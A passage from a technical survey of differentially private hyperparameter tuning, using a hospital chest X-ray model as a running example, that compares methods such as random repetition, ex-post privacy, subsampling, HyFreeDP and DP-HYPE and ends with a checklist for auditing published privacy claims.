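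If no setting reaches 90%, it runs about 80 times before giving up, and the hospital has to count the full 2.1 even though it has no model. Trying again with a target of 88% adds another 2.1. So the target needs to be realistic, but the hospital can't choose it by looking at exact results from the same patients. Liu and Talwar also give a private way to search for a target, but it would take far too much computing. With targets one percentage point apart, a 10% failure probability and $\varepsilon_0 = \varepsilon_t$, their bound allows more than $10^{40}$ runs.

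DP-SGD has a nonzero $\delta$, which the algorithm multiplies by $3e^{2\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_0}/\gamma$. This factor is about 2,000 in this example, so for a final $\delta$ of $10^{-6}$, each run needs a $\delta$ of about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. That is much less strict than the roughly $2 \times 10^{-19}$ that the theorem for random stopping would require with the same $\gamma$.

Noise in the scores can also cause a bad model to be released. Suppose $\varepsilon_v = 0.1$ and the nine bad settings each fall 30 answers, or 0.6 percentage points, short of the threshold. Each run with a bad setting then has about a 2.5% chance of passing. Since nine runs in ten use a bad setting, about 18% of the released models would come from one. At $\varepsilon_v = 1$ this almost never happens.

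### Tuning the privacy budget itself

In the threshold algorithm, every run has the same $\varepsilon$. A hospital with a firm accuracy target may instead want the smallest $\varepsilon$ that reaches it. That value depends on the patients' data, so the hospital needs a privacy guarantee whose $\varepsilon$ can depend on the result.

Katrina Ligett and colleagues proposed such a guarantee in 2017, under the name ex-post privacy. It attaches a number $\tilde\varepsilon(o)$ to each possible output $o$ and requires, for all neighbouring datasets,

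$$\Pr[M(D) = o] \le e^{\tilde\varepsilon(o)} \Pr[M(D') = o].$$

Before training, the hospital can promise Alice only the largest possible value of $\tilde\varepsilon$. Afterwards, it can tell her the value for the model it released, which may be much lower.

The obvious procedure is to double the budget until a model meets the target. If that requires $\varepsilon = 0.41$, the hospital trains at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, for a total of 1.5. In the worst case, doubling uses about four times the budget of a single run at the smallest sufficient $\varepsilon$.

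*Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) gives a method in which failed attempts don't add to the privacy loss. The hospital lists every combination of settings it might use, each with its own $\varepsilon_i$. It draws one secret whole number $k \ge 0$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon' k}$, where $\varepsilon'$ is a small extra privacy budget. It then trains each combination with probability $e^{-\varepsilon_i k}$ and releases the best result. If the released model used combination $i$, the privacy loss is at most $2\varepsilon_i + \varepsilon'$, even if the hospital also trained and rejected models with much larger budgets.

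The argument compares the procedure with Alice's data at some $k$ to the procedure without it at $k + 1$. A rival combination $j$ prevents the released model from winning only if the hospital trains $j$ and the result is better. Removing Alice can make a better result at most $e^{\varepsilon_j}$ times as likely, while raising $k$ by one makes training $j$ less likely by exactly that factor. Together, the two changes therefore don't make $j$ more likely to beat the released model, however large $\varepsilon_j$ is. The remaining factors are $e^{\varepsilon'}$ for the change in $k$, $e^{\varepsilon_i}$ for the lower chance of training the winner, and another $e^{\varepsilon_i}$ for Alice's effect on the winner's training. The same argument works with Alice added instead of removed.

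The ranking can include the privacy budget. If the hospital ranks every model that meets the target above every model that doesn't, and orders the passing models from lowest to highest $\varepsilon_i$, the procedure favours the passing model with the smallest budget. Scores computed from sensitive validation data still need noise.

When $\varepsilon'$ is small, $k$ is often large, and the hospital skips almost everything. It can compensate by listing each combination many times. Suppose one combination reaches the target in half of its runs, and the hospital wants a 90% chance of success. With $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon_i$, Ghazi and colleagues' theorem requires 120 copies, and the total is $3\varepsilon_i$. Reducing $\varepsilon'$ to $\varepsilon_i/2$ lowers the total to $2.5\varepsilon_i$ but raises the number of copies to about 2,400.

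Their machine learning experiments used ten budgets from 0.1 to 1 and 162 combinations of learning rate, epochs, batch size and clipping limit. The table gives the average $\varepsilon$ over 100 trials at $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The doubling method tuned the same settings by random repetition at each budget.

| Dataset | Target | Doubling | Ghazi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter activity | Mean squared error at most 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
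| MNIST | Accuracy at least 60% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Gisette | Accuracy at least 40% | 0.54 | 0.23 |

An older method, which adds noise to simpler models instead of using DP-SGD, needed between 0.33 and 0.77.

These targets are very easy. Gisette has two equally common classes, so random guessing would get 50%, and the Gisette row mostly measures how little privacy budget each method needs to release any model. Ghazi and colleagues don't report how often their method released nothing. With their $\varepsilon'$ of 0.01, $k$ is above 50 about 60% of the time. When it is, even a combination with the smallest budget has less than a 0.7% chance of running. Unless they listed each combination many times, the method should often have released nothing.

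They also tested the method on a simpler task, estimating to within 10% how many people had posted in each of many discussion threads. With a total $\varepsilon$ of 10 and Laplace noise, it produced 327 estimates on Reddit data, compared with 280 for doubling. With Gaussian noise, it did much worse than the alternatives. On the largest synthetic dataset, it produced 52 estimates, compared with 174 for doubling and 270 for a method designed for Gaussian noise. The method's advantage therefore seems to be in tuning complicated algorithms, where the specialised methods don't apply.

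### Raising the budget until a validation check passes

Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, noticed that nobody had proved that ex-post guarantees still hold after post-processing. They proved this for the definition above, at least for discrete and continuous outputs, but found that it fails for a popular relaxation with a $\delta$. Under that relaxation, merging two possible outputs into one, without using the data, can break the stated guarantee.

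Their alternative treats the reported $\varepsilon$ as part of the output. At a fixed order $\alpha > 1$, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{(y,\varepsilon) \sim M(D')}\left[e^{(1-\alpha)\varepsilon}\left(\frac{p_{M(D)}(y,\varepsilon)}{p_{M(D')}(y,\varepsilon)}\right)^{\alpha}\right] \le 1.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is constant, this is ordinary RDP. Ghazi and colleagues proposed an equivalent definition independently, but without the proof about post-processing.

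The hospital trains a model at a low budget and runs a private accuracy check on the validation patients. If the model fails, the hospital trains again with an additional budget. When a model passes, the total RDP bound is $\max(\sum_j \varepsilon_j, \varepsilon_{\text{check}})$, where the sum covers every training run so far and $\varepsilon_{\text{check}}$ covers all the checks together. Failed runs count in full, unlike in Ghazi and colleagues' method. In return, the hospital never skips a run at random, and it can publish all the intermediate models and say how many there were.

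Failed attempts can still improve the final estimate when the private output is a set of statistics. If the first noisy count isn't accurate enough, the hospital can release the count again with fresh noise and average the two, giving more weight to the more precise one. The average is as accurate as a single release with the combined budget. This is equivalent to the existing Brownian mechanism. Models trained with different settings can't in general be averaged this way.

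Räisä and colleagues tested the statistical version on Adult, a census dataset with 45,222 usable rows. They released noisy counts, generated synthetic data from them, trained a classifier on the synthetic data, and checked its accuracy on real validation rows. The target accuracy was 82.5%, just below the 82.9% that the classifier reached when the counts had no noise. They split the rows 40/40/20 into training, validation and test sets, and allowed seven privacy budgets between 0.01 and 1 in RDP at $\alpha = 20$.

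Over 50 repeats, the procedure usually stopped near the target, but not reliably above it. When the check added Gaussian noise to each accuracy, about 60% of the accepted results truly met the target on the validation set. The sparse vector technique reveals only whether each noisy score passes a noisy threshold. With this technique, about 40% of the accepted results met the target, though the procedure stopped at lower budgets.

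The noise in the check can explain much of this. The six Gaussian checks shared an RDP budget of 0.01, which requires noise with a standard deviation of about 77 correct answers. On 18,000 validation rows, that is 0.43 percentage points of accuracy, about the same as the gap between the target and the best achievable accuracy. With a validation set of 10% of the data, it would be 1.7 points. Räisä and colleagues found that validating on less than 40% of the data could improve test accuracy but increased the final $\varepsilon$. Accuracy probably improves because more data is left for training, while a noisier check can reject an adequate model and so move the procedure to the next budget.

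The savings are also proportionally smaller in ordinary DP than in RDP. Converting to ordinary DP at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ adds about 0.61 to each budget, so 0.01 becomes 0.62 and 1 becomes 1.61. Stopping at the lowest budget instead of the highest reduces the RDP bound by a factor of 100 but $\varepsilon$ by a factor of only 2.6.

### Reliability takes privacy or computing time

Without privacy, if half of all runs are good, the best of 20 is poor only about once in a million times. If each run has privacy loss $\varepsilon$, simple addition gives a total of $20\varepsilon$ for those 20 runs. Random stopping keeps the total at $3\varepsilon$ but needs about a million runs for the same reliability.

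It is possible to combine the two. The hospital can carry out the random-stopping procedure $c$ times and keep the best result, so that each procedure may fail much more often. These are the approximate figures for one failure in a million:

| Procedure | Total | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random stopping, once | $3\varepsilon$ | 1,000,000 |
| Random stopping, best of two | $6\varepsilon$ | 2,000 |
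| Random stopping, best of three | $9\varepsilon$ | 300 |
| Plain repetition, 20 runs | $20\varepsilon$ | 20 |

*Privacy-Computation Trade-Offs in Private Repetition and Metaselection* (Talwar, FORC 2025) proves that no general method can do much better. The proof uses two datasets that differ in several records. Nearly every run is good on the first dataset, but good runs are so rare on the second that a method with $T$ runs will probably see none and must then release a poor result. If the method's total privacy parameter is $c\varepsilon$, its behaviour on the two datasets can't differ too much, so it must also release a poor result on the first dataset with probability at least roughly $T^{-c}$. To fail with probability at most $\gamma$, the method therefore needs roughly $\gamma^{-1/c}$ runs, up to constant factors in the exponent. The number of runs also grows in proportion to $K$,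 the number of settings to choose from.

Those constants are large. For one failure in a million and a total of $3\varepsilon$, the inequality Talwar proves requires only 0.14 runs, which is less than one and so rules out nothing. The theorem shows how the number of runs must grow as failures become rarer, but it can't be used to calculate how many models a particular hospital has to train.

The threshold algorithm is consistent with Talwar's bound, which covers running time on every dataset, including those where no run reaches the target. On those datasets, the algorithm stops only after about $1/\gamma$ runs. If half of the runs reach the target, it needs only about two, however small $\gamma$ is.

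This trade-off affects real data releases. Israel's Ministry of Health used Liu and Talwar's method to release individual records of live births from 2014, as Shlomi Hod and Ran Canetti described in 2025. According to Talwar, a single run in that project could train a CTGAN, a neural network that generates synthetic tables, with one set of hyperparameters. The training would use DP-SGD or PATE, another private method. With ten settings and a 1% chance of failure, random stopping would need about 1,000 such runs.

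### Testing a setting instead of releasing a model

A hospital might want to know whether a setting works reliably before committing to it. It could go through its list of settings and look for the first one that reaches 90% accuracy in at least half of its runs. Liu and Talwar also introduced this problem, and *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay, 2026) gives a better solution.

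No private test can separate a success rate of 50% from one of 49% with certainty. A test instead has an acceptance rate $p^*$, above which it should accept, and a lower rejection rate $\bar p$, below which it should reject. Between the two it may do either. For small $p^*$, the ratio $p^*/\bar p$ in the new method is at most twice

$$\Lambda_t = \big(5t\ln^3(t+2)\big)^{(2+\theta)\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon}\,(4/\beta)^{(3+\theta+2/\theta)\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon}$$

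for the $t$-th setting on the list. Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the budget of one training run, $\varepsilon$ is the total for the whole test, $\beta$ is the failure probability, and $\theta > 0$ is a parameter that the hospital can choose. The corresponding factor in Liu and Talwar's version is about $(t/\beta^2)^{12\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon}$, which grows much faster.

The new method also gives a total with $\delta = 0$, even if the individual runs have a nonzero $\delta$. Liu and Talwar's version gives a total with a nonzero $\delta$, even though it requires runs with $\delta = 0$. The hospital can change the acceptance rate from one setting to the next in response to earlier answers.

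For training neural networks, the test is still guaranteed to reject only very poor settings. For example, at the tenth setting, with $\varepsilon_1 = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and an acceptance rate of 50%, the new method with $\theta = 1$ guarantees rejection only for settings that succeed less than about 0.4% of the time, compared with less than 0.03% for Liu and Talwar's. Chaturvedi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on this threshold for any method, which is about 35% in this example. The new method's error grows with $t$ and $1/\beta$ at a near-optimal rate, but its 0.4% threshold is still far below that limit.

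It also needs on the order of 600 training runs to evaluate that one setting, ignoring constant factors. The hospital has then chosen a setting but still has no model to release, and the final training run adds its own $\varepsilon$ to the total.

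## Tuning with less sensitive data or fewer runs

Random repetition and the threshold algorithm both train every trial model on all 50,000 of the hospital's training patients. The hospital can often reduce the privacy loss by tuning on other people's data or a small sample of its own, or by using a training method that needs less tuning.

### Public data and published defaults

If a similar public dataset exists, such as NIH ChestX-ray14, the hospital can try a thousand settings on it, keep the best, and train once on its own patients' data. The choice of settings doesn't depend on the patients' data, so the total privacy loss is the $\varepsilon$ of the single run.

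The trial runs should still use DP-SGD, even though the public images need no protection. Bu and Liu (2025) point out in *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* that the best learning rate can be much higher with DP than without it. The hospital should also tune on about as many images as it will train on, because the same noise harms training more when the dataset is small.

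Using published defaults adds no privacy loss only if nobody chose them using the same patients' data. If the hospital's own researchers once tuned a learning rate on these X-rays without differential privacy, reusing that rate still leaks information about the patients. Tuning on synthetic images from a private generator also adds no further privacy loss, but in DPImageBench it sometimes led to a much worse classifier.

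The bigger problem is that settings may transfer badly. In *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on image and text datasets and searched a full grid of learning rates, batch sizes and clipping limits. In most of their experiments, the best clipping limit $C$ was higher when $\varepsilon$ was smaller, the pretrained model weaker or the dataset harder. Many papers instead fix $C$ at 0.1 or 1 in all cases.

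This is surprising because the noise is proportional to $C$, and one would expect stronger privacy to favour a smaller limit. Rehn and colleagues attribute it to differences in gradient length. Suppose an easy example has a gradient of length 1 and a hard one a gradient of length 10. With $C = 10$, the hard example contributes ten times as much to the update, but with $C = 1$ both contribute equally. When noise slows learning, more examples stay hard, and a small $C$ removes most of what the model could learn from them.

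Batch size also depends on the computing budget. On CIFAR-100, training needed at least about 20 steps to do well. With eight passes over 50,000 images, that rules out batches larger than 20,000. Using all the data in every step by default would give only eight steps.

Rehn and colleagues' results suggest that if the hospital tunes on public data, it should use the same $\varepsilon$, pretrained model and number of epochs as in its final private run, and distrust defaults from papers that differ on these points. They didn't test tuning on public data, however.

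A compromise is to borrow most settings and privately tune only the one that most affects results. Alrawajfeh and colleagues tuned the learning rate this way for the methods they compared with PrivTab, clipping each record's validation loss at 5. Their final run also trained on the validation records, which added to those records' privacy loss.

### Smaller trial runs

Without public data, the hospital can tune on a random sample of its own patients. *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* gives the following procedure:

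1. Sample. Each training patient enters the tuning set independently with probability $q$, for example 10%.
2. Tune. The hospital runs random repetition on the tuning set.
3. Extrapolate. It keeps the clipping limit, noise level, sampling rate and number of steps, and multiplies the learning rate by the ratio of the two dataset sizes.
4. Train. It trains the final model on the remaining patients or on all of them.

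If the best learning rate for 5,000 patients is 0.05, the rate for all 50,000 is 0.5. Averaging over ten times as many patients makes the noise in each step ten times smaller, so a rate ten times higher injects the same total noise. This rule is for DP-SGD; with Adam, Koskela and Kulkarni got better results by leaving the rate unchanged.

The privacy saving is easiest to see in pure DP. Suppose every run is 1-DP and random repetition on the tuning set is 2-DP. Alice is in that set only one time in ten, and nobody outside knows whether she is. If the final run uses only the other patients, her total is

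$$\log\left(0.1\,e^{2} + 0.9\,e^{1}\right) \approx 1.16.$$

If the final run uses all the patients, tuning has an ε of $\log(1 + 0.1(e^2 - 1)) \approx 0.49$ and the final run has an ε of 1, for a total of 1.49. Random repetition on all the patients would have an ε of 2. Koskela and Kulkarni prove the corresponding bounds in RDP, which is needed for DP-SGD.

They tested both versions with $q = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, MNIST, FashionMNIST and IMDB, a set of film reviews. Both gave a better trade-off between accuracy and total $\varepsilon$ than random repetition on the full data. With an average of 15 trial runs, the full-data search took 6.06 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 9.03 times as long on FashionMNIST. The FashionMNIST figure is probably partly due to hardware, since they used two sets of GPUs of different speeds and the number of gradient calculations falls by a factor of at most 6.25. They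 picked the winning runs using the test images, which they treated as public.

This approach needs a large dataset. A tenth of the data is enough to compare learning rates with 50,000 patients, but probably not with 2,000. Rehn and colleagues' results also suggest caution about tuning the clipping limit this way, because a small sample makes the task harder and may favour a limit too high for the full data.

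*An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) mentions the related option of tuning at a smaller $\varepsilon$ and extrapolating. Ten trials at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ add up to a total $\varepsilon$ of only 0.5. But the best clipping limit and batch size both change with $\varepsilon$, so this option, too, is safest for tuning the learning rate.

The hospital can also tune on a smaller model. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) tune the learning rate on a narrow neural network and transfer it to a wider one of the same depth. Rules for doing this without DP already existed, but they fail with DP because the noise in each update grows with the network's width while the gradient doesn't. The new method trains the narrow network with more noise, so that the ratio of noise to gradient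 is the same in both networks.

For a GPT-2 model with 788 million parameters, they tuned on a version with 76 million. This reduced the theoretical compute by 90% and the time per run from about 30 minutes to 11. Their stated $\varepsilon = 2$ covers only the final training, so the hospital must do the search privately or on public data.

The extra noise keeps the privacy loss of a private search fairly low. The small GPT-2 is a quarter as wide, which calls for about twice the noise and so reduces the zCDP privacy loss of each run to about a quarter. Ten trials plus a final run at 0.1-zCDP then total about 0.35-zCDP, or $\varepsilon \approx 4.75$ at $\delta = 10^{-6}$, compared with 8.43 for ten full-size runs. Random repetition over full-size runs gives a lower $\varepsilon$ of 3.74 but takes far more computing.

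### Leaving less to tune

Automatic clipping removes the clipping limit $C$ by dividing each gradient by its own length, so that all of them have length 1. This is equivalent to choosing a $C$ smaller than the length of every gradient, because changing such a $C$ rescales the gradients and the noise together, and the learning rate can compensate.

Automatic clipping removes the need to tune a clipping limit. Rehn and colleagues found that it did about as well as a tuned limit on easier tasks, but clearly worse at small $\varepsilon$ on the harder datasets, SUN397 (scenes in 397 classes) and Cassava (diseased plants). It gives every gradient the same length, so hard examples can't affect the update more than easy ones.

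Bu and Liu add a way to set the learning rate during a single run. Every few steps, their method, HyFreeDP, measures the loss on the current batch at three points: the current model, one step forward along the noisy gradient, and one step back. It clips each example's loss, adds noise to the totals, and fits a parabola. If the losses are $L_0$, $L_+$ and $L_-$ and the current rate is $\eta$, the lowest point of the parabola gives the new rate:

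$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \eta\,\frac{L_- - L_+}{2(L_- + L_+ - 2L_0)}.$$

With losses of 1.06 one step back, 1.00 at the current model and 0.96 one step forward, the new rate is 2.5 times the old one.

Protecting the losses takes little of the privacy budget because a loss is a single number, while a gradient has millions of coordinates. HyFreeDP uses about 1% of the budget for the losses, which requires at most 1% more noise in the gradients. The reported $\varepsilon$ covers both the training and the choice of learning rate. Training takes 2% to 11% longer when HyFreeDP updates the learning rate every ten steps.

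These are test accuracies for a small vision transformer, a common type of image model, after full fine-tuning at $\varepsilon = 1$:

| Dataset | Grid search, privacy cost ignored | Simulated private search | HyFreeDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 93.0% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.7% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 34.6% | 91.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 67.0% | 28.2% | 74.7% |
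| Food101 | 70.4% | 19.1% | 68.0% |

HyFreeDP does about as well as a grid search whose privacy loss isn't counted. That search tries only five constant learning rates, so a method that changes the rate during training can beat it, even though Bu and Liu call the search an upper bound.

The comparison with private search is much less convincing. Bu and Liu simulated it by using 85% of the budget to train with a rate close to the best, and they blame the low accuracies on the extra noise. But reducing $\varepsilon$ from 3 to 1 lowered the grid-search accuracy on SVHN by less than two points. A 15% smaller budget can't plausibly lower accuracy by 55 points, so something else probably went wrong in those runs.

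HyFreeDP also still has hyperparameters. It uses default values for the batch size, the number of steps and the initial learning rate, though Bu and Liu raised the initial rate tenfold for one kind of fine-tuning. They consider batch size robust enough not to need tuning, but Rehn and colleagues' results contradict this.

### Guided search

Random search becomes impractical when there are many settings. With ten possible values for each of 20 settings, there are $10^{20}$ combinations. Bayesian optimization instead fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose what to try next.

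*Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning using Local Bayesian Optimization* (Sopa, Avella Medina and colleagues, 2025) describes a private tuning method called DP-GIBO. It tries a few settings near the current ones and estimates, for each validation patient, which change would reduce that patient's loss fastest. It then clips each estimate to a maximum length $B$, averages them, adds noise, and takes a small step in the resulting direction. The method closely resembles DP-SGD, but it updates hyperparameters instead of model parameters.

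For $n$ validation patients and $T$ steps, $\mu$-GDP requires noise with standard deviation $2B\sqrt{T}/(n\mu)$ in each coordinate. With 5,000 patients, 25 steps and $\mu = 1$ (about $\varepsilon = 4.4$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$), the standard deviation is only $0.002B$.

In a regression task, random search was competitive when tuning two penalty weights but fell far behind when tuning 10 or 20. DP-GIBO stayed close to its non-private version in all three cases. At $\mu = 1$, it also clearly beat random search when tuning 103 settings of a support vector machine on CT scans.

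However, this guarantee covers only the validation patients. Sopa and colleagues assume that the training data is public or that each training run is private on its own. The number of runs grows with the number of settings, and for DP-SGD, the earlier example gave $\varepsilon = 33.5$ for 100 composed runs. DP-GIBO therefore suits a hospital that trains on public X-rays and tunes on its own patients. It also handles only continuous settings, and it may stop at a combination that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

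### Voting on settings

Several hospitals may want to train a model together without pooling their records. *DP-HYPE* (Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi, 2025) lets them choose the settings by a vote. Each hospital trains a model with every candidate setting on its own data, without DP, then votes for its best $k$ and adds a little noise to its votes. A cryptographic protocol reveals only the noisy totals, and the candidate with the highest total wins. DP-HYPE is a different method from DP-HyPO, the adaptive version of random repetition.

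Replacing one hospital's entire dataset can remove $k$ votes and add $k$ others, so the list of totals has sensitivity $\sqrt{2k}$, regardless of the number of candidates. The guarantee protects all of a hospital's data.

The vote's reliability depends on the number of candidates. For $k = 5$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise in each total needs a standard deviation of about 12.5 votes. If every good candidate leads every bad one by 60 votes, Liebenow and colleagues' bound puts the chance of picking a good one at no less than 96% with 95 bad candidates, but no less than 63% with 995.

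They tested 100 combinations of learning rate, decay and momentum with 50, 100 and 250 simulated clients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Adult. They report that accuracy was close to that of the best combination, even at small $\varepsilon$, when the clients had similar data, and lower when the data differed more.

The paper gives 12.5 as the variance of the noise for $\varepsilon = 1$, but by its own theorem this must be the standard deviation. With a variance of 12.5, the true $\varepsilon$ would be about 4.2. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the standard deviation has to be about 100. No candidate can get more than 50 votes from the 50 clients, so noise would mostly decide the winner. The public code is worth checking to see which noise level produced the results at small $\varepsilon$.

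The method needs many participants, because noise of 12.5 votes would obscure the result of a vote among ten hospitals. The $\varepsilon$ covers only the vote. Liebenow and colleagues trained their final models without DP, so a real project has to add the privacy loss from private training.

### The claim of constant overhead

A single hospital can use a similar idea by splitting its own patients into groups. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2022) claim in *Constant-overhead Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning* that the privacy loss their version adds does not depend on the number of candidates or on the $\varepsilon$ of a training run.

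One method splits the training set into $k$ disjoint parts and, for each candidate, trains one model on each part. These models don't have to be private. The candidate's score is their average validation accuracy. Each patient can affect only one of the $k$ models, and so can change the score by at most $1/k$.

The algorithm then looks for the highest accuracy that any candidate can reach. It starts from a low target $u_0$ and runs a noisy check of whether any candidate passes. After a success it raises the target and doubles the size of the next increase, and after a failure it halves the increase. Once the increases are smaller than the resolution $g$, it stops and trains privately with the last candidate that passed. If each check costs $\varepsilon_c$, the best accuracy is $u^*$ and the final run costs $\varepsilon$, the total is

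$$\varepsilon + O\left(\log\frac{u^* - u_0}{g}\right)\varepsilon_c.$$

This formula doesn't include the number of candidates, but the overhead depends on how far accuracy can rise and how finely the hospital measures it. Going from 50% to 90% in steps of one point gives $n = 40$ possible increases. In simulations, the number of checks was about $3 \log n$, or 11 here with natural logarithms. At $\varepsilon_c = 0.1$ per check, the search adds about 1.1 to $\varepsilon$.

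The formula also includes an extra $\delta'$ of order $n^{-gk\varepsilon_c/4}\log n$, which covers the chance that the search runs longer than expected. Ding, Wu and colleagues recommend $k \ge 5/\varepsilon_c$, or 50 parts in this case. Ignoring constant factors, $\delta'$ is then about 3.5, which gives no privacy guarantee because it is above 1. The hospital would need about 16,000 parts with three patients each to bring $\delta'$ down to $10^{-6}$. A simple fix is to stop the search after a fixed number of checks. With at most 20 checks, the search has a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and needs no $\delta'$.

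Even with that repair, the noise seems too large for any method to rank the candidates. The algorithm adds Laplace noise of scale $4/(k\varepsilon_c)$ to each score, which is 0.8 for the recommended $k$, or 80 percentage points of accuracy. Ding, Wu and colleagues report near-best choices at this noise level, but they tested the algorithm on random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of the scores of trained models.

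Report noisy max on the same averaged scores would do better. For a single selection at $\varepsilon = 1.1$ with 50 parts, the noise has scale $2/(50 \times 1.1) \approx 0.036$, or 3.6 points. Its privacy loss doesn't depend on the number of candidates or the range of accuracies either. The useful part of the method is therefore the split, which limits how much one training patient can change a score. The hospital still has to train 50 models per candidate, on 1,000 patients each, and the best setting for 1,000 patients may not suit 50,000.

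### Which method to use

This table is a rough guide for a hospital that will train its final model with DP-SGD.

| Settings to choose | Sensitive data | Similar public data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few or many | Any amount | Yes | Tune DP-SGD on the public data, then train once |
| Two or three candidates | Any amount | No | Train them all and add up the cost |
| Learning rate and clipping limit | Small | No | HyFreeDP, if the task is fairly easy |
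| Many | Small | No | Defaults for most settings, private search for the learning rate |
| Many | Tens of thousands of records | No | Random repetition on a 10% sample |
| Ten or more, all continuous | Thousands of validation records | For training only | DP-GIBO |
| Many | Spread over 100 or more institutions | No | DP-HYPE |

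## How to check a published privacy claim

A claim such as "$\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$" is hard to judge unless you know how the developer built the model. Asking the five questions below will reveal most of the gaps in such a claim. A reviewer can look for the answers in the paper, and an auditor or data protection officer can ask the developer for answers and the training logs.

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
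|---|---|---|
| What is one record? | One patient, with all of that patient's images | "One sample", or one image when patients have several |
| Which records did each choice use? | A list of all the choices, with the records and the $\varepsilon$ for each | An $\varepsilon$ for training only |
| How many training runs used the sensitive data? | One, or ten with a total $\varepsilon$ for all ten | "We tuned the hyperparameters" |
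| Did the developer release the scores behind a choice? | No, only the winner | Yes, a plot of exact validation accuracy |
| Is the final test accuracy exact? | No, it includes noise, with an $\varepsilon$ for the test patients | Yes, and the test patients have no $\varepsilon$ |

### An image or a person

The first thing to check is the unit of privacy, because all the other numbers depend on it. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, about 3.5 per patient. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2025) proposes CheXpert as a standard test for private classifiers and defines neighbouring datasets as differing in one entry, which appears to mean one image. If so, a patient with four X-rays in the training set would have a bound of $4\varepsilon$.

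The patient's $\delta$ grows even faster. If each image has an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee, the general rule for a patient with $k$ images gives

$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$ per image, a patient with four images has $\varepsilon = 4$ and $\delta \approx 3 \times 10^{-5}$. For a patient with 20 images, $\delta$ is above 1, so there is no guarantee. The guarantee can be better if the developer analyzes DP-SGD directly for whole patients.

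DPImageBench's privacy guarantees protect single images. In the University of Virginia dissertation that includes the benchmark, Gong warns that such guarantees "do not by themselves imply person-level DP" when a patient contributes several images. The problem is probably worst for Camelyon. Its 337,340 small images come from large scans of lymph node tissue, so one patient may well contribute hundreds or thousands of them. A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ per image would give such a patient almost no formal protection.

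The definition of neighbouring datasets can also leave part of a record unprotected. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, two datasets are neighbours if one record is replaced by another from the same group, so the guarantee doesn't hide which group a record belongs to. One experiment divides bank account applications into four groups, by whether the application was fraudulent and whether the applicant was under or over 50, so the stated $\varepsilon = 1$ doesn't hide whether an application was fraudulent.

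### Which records each choice used

For this question, it helps to write down every step and then look for an $\varepsilon$ next to each one. This is the result for DPImageBench:

| Step | Sensitive images it uses | Does the stated $\varepsilon$ cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the generator's design and settings | Not stated | No |
| Train the generator | Training set | Yes |
| Choose a classifier checkpoint by Noisy SenV | Validation set | Yes |
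| Measure how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones | Real images, without noise | No |
| Measure the classifier's final accuracy | Test set, without noise | No |

Gong and colleagues disclose in an appendix that, like earlier work on private image synthesis, they ignore the privacy cost of tuning the generators. To limit the effect of this omission, they keep the default settings from each method's public code wherever possible.

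This helps less than it might seem to, because MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 are standard test cases in this field, and the people who set the defaults had probably already tuned on some of them.

Some design choices also seem to have been based on results. Gong and colleagues gave DP-GAN a newer network, BigGAN, which improved its images. They used the same network for the other GAN-based methods except GS-WGAN, which they excluded because of poor performance. They don't say which data they used to judge performance. If they used the sensitive data, these choices were also tuning decisions. A reviewer should ask how the network was chosen, as well as the learning rate.

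Checking a privacy claim also means checking whether the public training data contains any of the private data. Many private models start from a model that someone else trained on images from the internet. In one of their benchmark categories, Mokhtari and colleagues allow any public training data unless the private dataset has leaked into it. If a hospital's X-rays are already in the public collection, the privacy guarantee from DP-SGD doesn't cover their use in the first round of training.

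### How many runs

The $\varepsilon$ of the selected run covers only that run, so the privacy accounting must also include the other runs made during tuning. These include repeats of one setting with new random seeds, and abandoned runs whose results influenced what the developer did next. Papers often describe only the best setting, so an auditor should ask for the logs.

Random repetition is a special case because its guarantee requires the number of runs to stay secret. An auditor can check the number in confidence, but the published statement should give only the distribution it was drawn from and that distribution's mean.

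In DPImageBench, each $\varepsilon$ covers one training run of one generator. That is reasonable for describing a single method, but Gong and colleagues also offer the software to people who want to use it on their own private images. If a hospital tries all 12 methods at $\varepsilon = 1$ and keeps the best, simple addition gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 12 for its training patients, even though each result is labeled $\varepsilon = 1$.

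The validation patients' total privacy loss stays at 1 if the hospital puts the checkpoints from all 12 methods into a single noisy selection, but it also reaches 12 if the hospital runs a separate selection for each method, not counting any later comparison between the winners.

### Published scores and test accuracy

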